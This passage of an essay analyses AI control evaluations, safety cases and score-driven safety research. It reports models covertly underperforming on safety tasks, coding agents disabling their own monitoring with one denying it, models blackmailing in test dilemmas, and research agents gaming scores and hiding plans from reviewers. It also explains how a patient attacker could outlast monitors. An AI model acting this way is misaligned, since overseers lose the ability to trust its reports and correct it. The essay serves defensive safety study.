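| The test tasks resemble real use | The same attacks succeed more often on a sample of the company's real tasks |
| The judge recognises every harm that matters | People find harm in a sample of attempts that the judge passed as harmless |
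| The list of harms is complete | An incident or near miss involves a harm that isn't on the list |
| The company runs the defence that the red team tested | An inventory finds AI systems working without it |
| Operators respond to alarms as the test supposes | In a drill, staff ignore an alarm or act too late |

Test tasks often resemble real use less than they seem to. Google DeepMind has argued that its models lack the abilities they would need to scheme effectively. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites an analysis that found DeepMind's test tasks gave only weak support for the claim that the models lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness in real deployments. Those tasks tested models rather than safeguards, but someone who builds a safeguard has to make the same inference from test to deployment. A harsher test can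 make that inference safer. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests testing some safeguards with others absent, so that the full set should do better.

Reviewing a sample of the attempts can reveal harm that the judge missed, but not harm that appears only later, such as a flaw in a program that nobody runs until the following year.

It is harder to check whether the list is complete, because a test can't cover a harm that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report sets out eight routes by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and argues that the risk from other routes is low. Even thorough tests of the safeguards on those eight routes would not confirm that the others pose little risk.

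Companies don't always run the defences they have. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but it left them off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These filters guard against human misuse, not against an uncooperative AI system, but a good score for any defence doesn't show that a deployment is safe if the defence is off.

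### When a model plays the attacker

Control evaluations don't rely on the AI system behaving honestly when tested, a considerable strength that matters more as models get better at recognising tests. Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

Testers can't assume that models behave better when they notice a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with a strong tendency to reason about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the company. A control evaluation avoids this problem because the red team tells the system to attack, so good behavior counts only as a failure to attack.

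But a model that plays the attacker may not try its hardest. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as work on AI capabilities. As Zvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety tasks and 16% for the capabilities tasks. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in their own work, where the company's monitors mostly hadn't flagged it.

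OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra was underperforming strategically. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the company thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation but can't rule out motives that the model left out of its written reasoning. The report adds that hidden underperformance could lead red-team researchers to misjudge what a model can do.

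These were coding tasks, so they don't show how much a model would hold back when attacking a defence. If the same proportion applied, a measured success rate of 2% would correspond to a true rate of 3.2%. A model that holds back on every attack would also do badly against defences known to be weak, so positive controls would expose it. They would miss a model that beats the weak defences and deliberately fails against the real one.

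Human red teams may not be able to stand in for AI systems far beyond human ability.

### How many chances does the attacker get?

A 2% success rate sounds low, but a deployed AI system may get many chances. Suppose it makes 35 attempts against defence E, each with an independent 2% chance of success, and nobody responds to the failures. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 51%

Now suppose that each attempt also has a 60% chance of being caught before it does harm, and that the company ends the deployment at the first catch. The remaining 38% of attempts fail unnoticed, and the system can try again. The chance that it succeeds before anyone catches it is:

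0.02 + 0.38 × 0.02 + 0.38² × 0.02 + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 3%

The defence and its attack success rate are the same in both cases. The risk falls from 51% to 3% because staff act on the alarms. If they act on only some of them, the result lies in between:

| Share of alarms that lead staff to end the deployment | Chance of at least one success in 35 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| One in ten | 24% |
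| Half | 6% |
| All | 3% |

The speed of the response matters too. If ten copies of the system each make one attempt before anyone can act on the first alarm, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%.

Anthropic's risk report similarly argues that a model causing harm would probably make several attempts, that many would happen where the company monitors, and that staff would then detect at least one and limit the damage.

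This reasoning is weakest against a patient attacker. The 2% might be an average over tasks, with the attack always working on one task in 50 and never on the rest. An AI that could recognise the vulnerable tasks would wait for one and succeed on its first attempt. Evaluators should therefore report how success varies between tasks and let the red team choose when to attack.

### When the cause may not be hostile

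In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened the monitoring of their work during routine jobs. It said both had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. One agent then wrongly denied what it had done.

The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were trying too hard to finish their jobs, not trying to escape supervision. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring.

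A control evaluation assumes a deliberate adversary. A hostile system could do on purpose anything that an over-persistent one does by mistake, so in principle a defence that stopped every possible attack would also stop those mistakes.

In practice, a red team tries only some attacks, and it looks for ones that cause a harm on the evaluation's list. An agent that switches off an alarm and then resumes its task may cause none of those harms, so the evaluation might not count what it did. Such mistakes could also be far more common than attacks, since an agent may run into an inconvenient safeguard during ordinary work.

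The assumption about operators is more doubtful. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI didn't give either incident its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately, and nothing automatically stopped either run. A company that suspects an innocent cause is also more likely to fix the immediate problem and carry on. That response may be sensible, but the 3% figure is based on a different one.

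Evaluators could partly fill this gap by giving ordinary agents routine work, with no instruction to attack, and counting how often they weaken the defence. But the result would again depend on how a model behaves when it may know it is being tested.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to require a safety case for how it monitors each category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short.

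### What a safety case does with the score

A safety case has to connect the score to a particular use. The definition AISI adopted in 2024 from a British defence standard requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". So a company can't reuse a safety case for coding agents when it gives the same agents access to its payroll.

AISI expects a safety case to combine several kinds of evidence: the failure of a well-incentivised red team, experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments for why a safeguard works, and evidence about the deployment, the possible harms and the company's organisation. It says a red team's failure deserves trust only if there is a positive argument that the team was capable and had good reasons to succeed. A control evaluation can show that the red team failed, and positive controls can help show that the team was capable.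 Evidence that staff respond to alarms must come from elsewhere, such as records of drills.

The score also measures only part of the risk. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes a control argument as an estimate of the chance of an unacceptable outcome *if* the AI system schemes. Suppose that chance is 3% and the chance of scheming, estimated from separate evidence, is 10%. The overall risk from scheming would then be 0.3%. The builder of the defence can claim credit only for the 3%, because the 10% depends on how somebody else trained the model.

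METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combines evidence in a similar way. It assesses whether AI agents inside companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. A red-teaming exercise is one of its sources, along with tests of the models and information from the companies.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that many of the safety cases AI researchers use treat a system as safe because its developer found no problems with it at deployment. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the planes don't crash in tests. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

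This is a fair criticism of a safety case that consists of little more than a good control score. It is less damaging to the score itself, since aircraft makers also test their engines, for example against bird strikes, but don't rely on the tests alone. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who introduced control evaluations, is more sceptical. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

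A written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. A builder whose score appears in such an argument should want the same scrutiny, because a weak argument can lead people to dismiss a good score.

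### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

Accepting every step of a safety case doesn't settle how confident to be in its conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate this for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to be true. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48%.

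Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in judgements about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case would have many more components. The same arithmetic applies to the six assumptions behind a control score. Someone who is 95% sure of each and treats them as independent should be only about 74% sure that all six hold.

They leave open whether a practical method exists, because their result depends on the structure of the argument. Several arguments for the same claim could help. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, but two arguments that rely on the same red team are not independent.

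Another difficulty is where the individual probabilities come from. Barrett and colleagues propose a structured forecasting exercise that uses AI models instead of human experts, so that outsiders can repeat it. This would not necessarily make the estimates more accurate.

A less ambitious approach is to ask where the argument is weakest. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that DeepMind's safety case didn't analyse how much confidence each of its claims needed. The review recommends that reviewers ask developers how confident they are in the main claim, or at least which parts of the argument they consider weakest. Ideally, reviewers would identify the weakest parts themselves before seeing the developers' answer.

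Even rough numbers can help with this. Suppose the company using defence E is 90% sure that its staff will end the deployment at the first alarm, and thinks that otherwise they will never respond. The overall chance that an attack succeeds is:

0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 51% ≈ 8%

Nearly two-thirds of this risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that nobody responds. Replacing E with a defence that halves the attack success rate would reduce the total to about 4%. Keeping E and making certain that the staff respond would reduce it to about 3%. The 90% is a guess, but the company would still learn that it should run a drill before paying for a better defence.

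### Printing the condition

The builder deserves credit for showing that a particular red team succeeded in 2% of its attempts, whatever the company does later. But the claim that the company faces a 3% risk depends on people and systems that the builder may not control. The builder shouldn't be blamed if staff ignore an alarm, but should mention the dependence on staff when giving the 3% figure.

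A builder could print the condition next to the score, in words that a buyer can check:

> A red team succeeded in 2% of attempts against defence E. If an AI system made up to 35 attempts in this deployment, we estimate a 3% chance of at least one success. This estimate holds only under certain conditions. The AI system must be no better at attacking than the red team, whose results on known weak defences we publish. The system's work must resemble the test tasks, and it must not be able to pick out the tasks on which attacks work best. The judge must miss harms no more often than the rate we publish, and the attached list must include all the harms that matter. Defence E must run on all of the system's work, including any new work the system starts. Safeguards must catch at least 60% of attempts before they do harm, and staff must end the deployment at the first catch, before another attempt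 begins. If any of these conditions stops being true, we will withdraw the 3% estimate until someone has reassessed the risk.

The builder should list each condition with the person who checks it and the date of the last check. The builder can check the judge, but only the company can check its staff. An outside reviewer should be able to see both sets of records. If nobody has checked a condition, the builder should say so in the same place.

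## Does the score steer builders to the work that matters?

Builders who earn credit through a score will tend to work on whatever improves it. This is good if the score tracks safety closely, but otherwise it can waste years of effort. Researchers argued about this in August 2025 when discussing a neighbouring field.

### Marks, Ngo and the value of a number

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, started the dispute with *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay contrasting alignment with fields where researchers agree on how to measure progress. Marks observes that people in those fields could game their measures but mostly don't. He also lists what alignment researchers lose without such a measure. Newcomers don't know what to work on. Nobody can tell which of the field's large bets are working, so a few senior figures, who disagree with one another,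 decide what counts as important. A project gets roughly one piece of feedback, which is how well people receive the finished paper.

Marks proposes a measure for alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for behaviour or goals its developers didn't intend. An AI investigator examines test models, and researchers build tools to help it succeed more often. Marks notes that control is more measurable by design.

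Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that a "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. Ngo argues that major advances replace the concepts people used before, so nobody can score them in advance. For example, predicting which open problems in biology the theory of evolution would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory. Ngo also thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Ngo thinks Marks's list of problems describes a healthy young field, in which junior researchers ought to be unsure what to work on and should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, instead of optimising a proxy that somebody else designed.

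Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none and denied having called for metrics in general. The post proposes one specific metric, and Marks wanted objections to it. Marks also argued that Ngo's examples count against setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not the result is a number. Researchers can show that an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can, as the atomic physicists of 1945 did by getting a bigger explosion from each gram of material than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

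The two are closer than their exchange suggests. Ngo says that people who know which metric they are trying to improve are doing engineering, and that some people should do engineering, for example in cybersecurity. Control is much closer to cybersecurity than to a theory of how AI systems acquire goals, so Ngo's objection applies less to a control score than to the auditing score. Still, even a good control score could draw junior researchers away from harder scientific questions, just because they can get credit for control work sooner.

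### A number for today and a number for later

A commenter who writes as one of control's developers pointed out that "having a metric" can mean two things. Researchers may have a number they can optimise today to direct their work, or they may expect to have one later, when dangerous systems exist and somebody has to make them safe. The commenter thinks control's advantage over alignment lies mainly in the second sense.

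In a few years, a company may have a model that could do serious harm. It could have a red team use that model to attack its safeguards, and the result would bear directly on the risk. It would have no comparable test of the model's goals. A further reason, suggested in a reply to the commenter, is that control evaluations mostly test ability, so evaluators can rerun them on each new model without much adjustment for changes in how its developers built it.

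If the commenter is right, building a defence and having it scored in 2026 is mainly useful as practice. The company will probably have replaced the defence by the time the risk is greatest, but it will still need people who know how to build a testbed and judge a red team. The commenter therefore wants researchers to improve their techniques on a stand-in for the future test, and to improve the test itself, but a builder's score gives credit only for better techniques.

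The later metric may also be useful only for a limited time. Another commenter expected auditing scores to become less informative once models can reliably manipulate their own evaluations. Control evaluations have a similar problem if the model playing the attacker holds back.

### Work that earns no score

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* covers several kinds of constructive work besides control. These include measuring how aligned a model is, understanding what it is "thinking" when it produces an answer, supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, and removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

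Control scores most undervalue work that tries to change a model's goals. Because a control evaluation assumes a hostile model, a training method that makes the model less likely to be hostile can't improve the result. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of scheming and a 3% chance that a scheming model succeeds, cutting the 10% to 1% would reduce the overall risk tenfold without changing the control score. A defence would have to cut the 3% to 0.3% to do as much good. A funder who looked only at control scores would put no money into reducing the chance of scheming.

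A framework that Anthropic listed in June 2026 is a partial exception. It uses red-teaming to evaluate training methods meant to counter harm that a scheming model spreads over many tasks, for instance by deliberately doing poor alignment research. People who work on training can therefore earn some credit in the same kind of red-team game.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can earn credit indirectly. Anthropic's recommendations include monitors that read a model's internal activity as it runs, and a builder could enter one as a defence. But a researcher who explains why a model behaves as it does, without building anything, has nothing to enter, and neither does a theorist who proves that a class of defences can't work, although the proof might save builders years.

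The people who build the testbeds don't get a score either, though everyone else's score depends on their work. Marks estimates that one test model with a hidden aim took 8–12 person-months to build. About 30% of that went on developing a training technique, and Marks guesses that another model of similar quality would now take 1.5–3 person-months. Ryan Greenblatt, the control researcher, had called building good auditing testbeds "a huge pain", and Marks confirmed it.

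Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, wrote in the same discussion that most of the difficulty and most of the value lie in building good test models. On the evaluation side, Roger most wants models on which existing methods realistically score zero. This suggests that testbed makers could earn verifiable credit by publishing a testbed on which every current defence fails. Anyone could confirm the failures, much as they can confirm a breaker's demonstration, but whether the testbed is realistic would remain a matter of judgement.

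### Looking for a planted flaw

Auditing games are the closest parallel in alignment research to control evaluations. In the original game, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden, unwanted objective, and four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing the objective. The organisers knew the answer, as they do in a control evaluation, but builders in an auditing game make tools for finding a flaw rather than defences against an attack.

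Human investigators can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Marks therefore thinks AI investigators are essential. They can start each game without knowing the answer, so a researcher can rerun it throughout a project to see whether a tool is improving.

When Marks wrote the post, the field had only one high-quality testbed for open-ended audits. AuditBench has since added 56 models, but its results also show how much a score depends on how the flaw was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models a hidden behaviour through example conversations and others through synthetic documents. The investigator found the behaviour substantially more often in the models trained on documents. How the models were trained not to confess also made a large difference. A toolmaker could therefore get a better score by choosing models whose flaws are easier to find,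 and nobody knows which kind of planted flaw a real, unintended one would resemble.

Averages can also hide a useful tool. In one group of AuditBench models, a tool for interpreting a model's internal activity raised the investigator's success rate on hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%, but such tools weren't the best performers across all the models. Roger had expected something like this, because a tool will often either work on a given test model or fail. He therefore cares less about a rise from 50% to 60% than about whether the tool obviously helps with some part of the problem. Marks takes the continuous score more seriously. For control, Roger's point suggests that a defence that stops one kind of sabotage completely and misses the rest could rank badly by itself but be valuable alongside others.

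Greenblatt's largest concern is that the testbeds will differ too much from the kinds of misalignment that matter most. Current models don't reliably conceal secret aims, so investigators can learn a lot just by testing how they behave. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the most worrying future systems, so a tool that relies on it could do well on the testbeds but fail on those systems.

Marks suggests supplementing planted flaws with natural ones. Researchers could audit a model the public has already used and check whether the investigator finds the problems users found, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Control evaluators could similarly recreate real incidents and check whether a defence would have stopped them. These tests would show whether success on planted problems carries over to any real ones, though they wouldn't help with flaws nobody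 has noticed yet.

### Training for the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear measured example of a misleading score. The paper's test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time.

To fix this, Kutasov and colleagues generated many similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples of an assistant behaving well in them. They tried several versions of this, then a quite different approach in which a person faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training text in the table is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

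| What the training examples show | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| An assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An assistant advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

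The last two methods score equally well on the test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, which cover a broader range of bad behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, using about one twenty-eighth as much training text as the largest set of dilemmas.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in models it released. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

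Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked better because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. In the most important step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Without this step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Most of the experiments used older, mid-sized or small Claude models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

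They consider it risky to train a model on the kind of dilemma the test uses, because this makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. But they think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak.

A builder who tunes a defence on a control testbed takes a similar risk. An adaptive red team can expose a defence fitted to old attacks. But the red team works within the testbed's tasks, tools and definitions of harm, so it may miss a defence that is overfitted to them.

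### Keeping a testbed back

The usual remedy is a held-out testbed, which builders never see while they work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is a version of the study in which AI systems devised training methods. It measures how much goes wrong when builders optimise only one benchmark. For each method, it reports the fraction of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that the method closed.

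One team of AI researchers worked on a single benchmark for resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an outsider hides in the material a model reads). Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team hadn't seen, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Chen and colleagues then gave three teams a different jailbreak benchmark each. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but its best method made almost no difference, on average, to the measures the team hadn't worked on.

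In the main experiment, each team had three to five benchmarks and tried to raise their geometric mean. With two benchmarks, this is the square root of the product of the two results. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on the other scores 16%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%, so neglecting one benchmark lowers the score sharply. For all ten alignment failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. Control evaluators could also penalise neglect by scoring each defence on several testbeds and reporting its worst result.

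Measuring usefulness needs the same care. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for making models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those they accepted. Their check on general ability was looser. It used 200 questions, which was enough to detect only drops bigger than about 11 to 13 points. For five of the ten failures, it passed a method that lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 9.5 to 12 points. A control evaluation with too few ordinary tasks could also miss a large loss of usefulness.

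Hidden testbeds become less reliable with use, because builders learn a little about a testbed each time they see their score on it. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which method to study further, so they relied on a separate open-ended audit for the final check. A hidden testbed may also miss the same problems as the public ones if the same people designed both.

Secrecy also makes verifiable credit harder to earn, because outsiders can't check a score from a testbed they can't see. As a compromise, an independent body could score every defence once on a hidden testbed, publish the testbed with all the results, and use a new one for the next round. Builders could practise on the old ones. But somebody would have to make a new testbed for each round, and Marks estimates that even a single test model takes more than a month to make.

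### When the builder is an AI system

An AI system can also work to improve a score if a computer can calculate it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The researchers scored each solution on a scale where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means as good as training on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

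The study by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that the AI researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the failure. They overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, although the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans earned $150.

Control seems well suited to this approach because many defences are software, a program can often check whether an attack succeeded, and an AI red team can attack each new version. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AISI, 2026) distinguishes crisp research tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Calculating an attack success rate is crisp, but deciding whether the testbed resembles real use is fuzzy, and an AI builder could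 get an excellent score without anyone having settled that question.

The AI agents doing the research also cheated, even though Wen and colleagues kept the answers out of their reach and tried to remove exploitable patterns from the data. The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

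Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In two-thirds of these cases, the AI researcher just reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In some of the others, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection. One that optimized harder for its score might tamper with the scoring itself.

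Even the crudest of these tricks could distort a control score. Suppose defence B's true attack success rate is 6%, and an AI builder submits 150 versions of it, none of them any better. If each version faces 500 independent attempts, about 30 should succeed against a typical version, but only about 17, or 3.4%, against the luckiest. The builder would seem to have cut the attack success rate by more than 40%. Evaluators can prevent this by retesting the winning version on fresh attempts, as they can when picking the strongest attack.

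Other errors would survive a second test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when people train AI systems to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Similarly, an AI builder that optimises a control score could, without any intention to deceive, produce a defence that fails in ways the judge misses. If the builder, red team and judge all run on the same model, they may also share blind spots. The company needed a control evaluation because it didn't trust its AI system, so it has reason to worry if a similar system designs the safeguards. It should at least have independent people, or a different model, attack the result.

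Evidence on whether such work transfers to real products is mixed. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Anthropic's production system, where it gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the idea badly. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work for about 60 hours on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on a test it hadn't been trained for.

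Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If this is also true of control, builders' skills will matter most in making testbeds, work that doesn't count toward their score.
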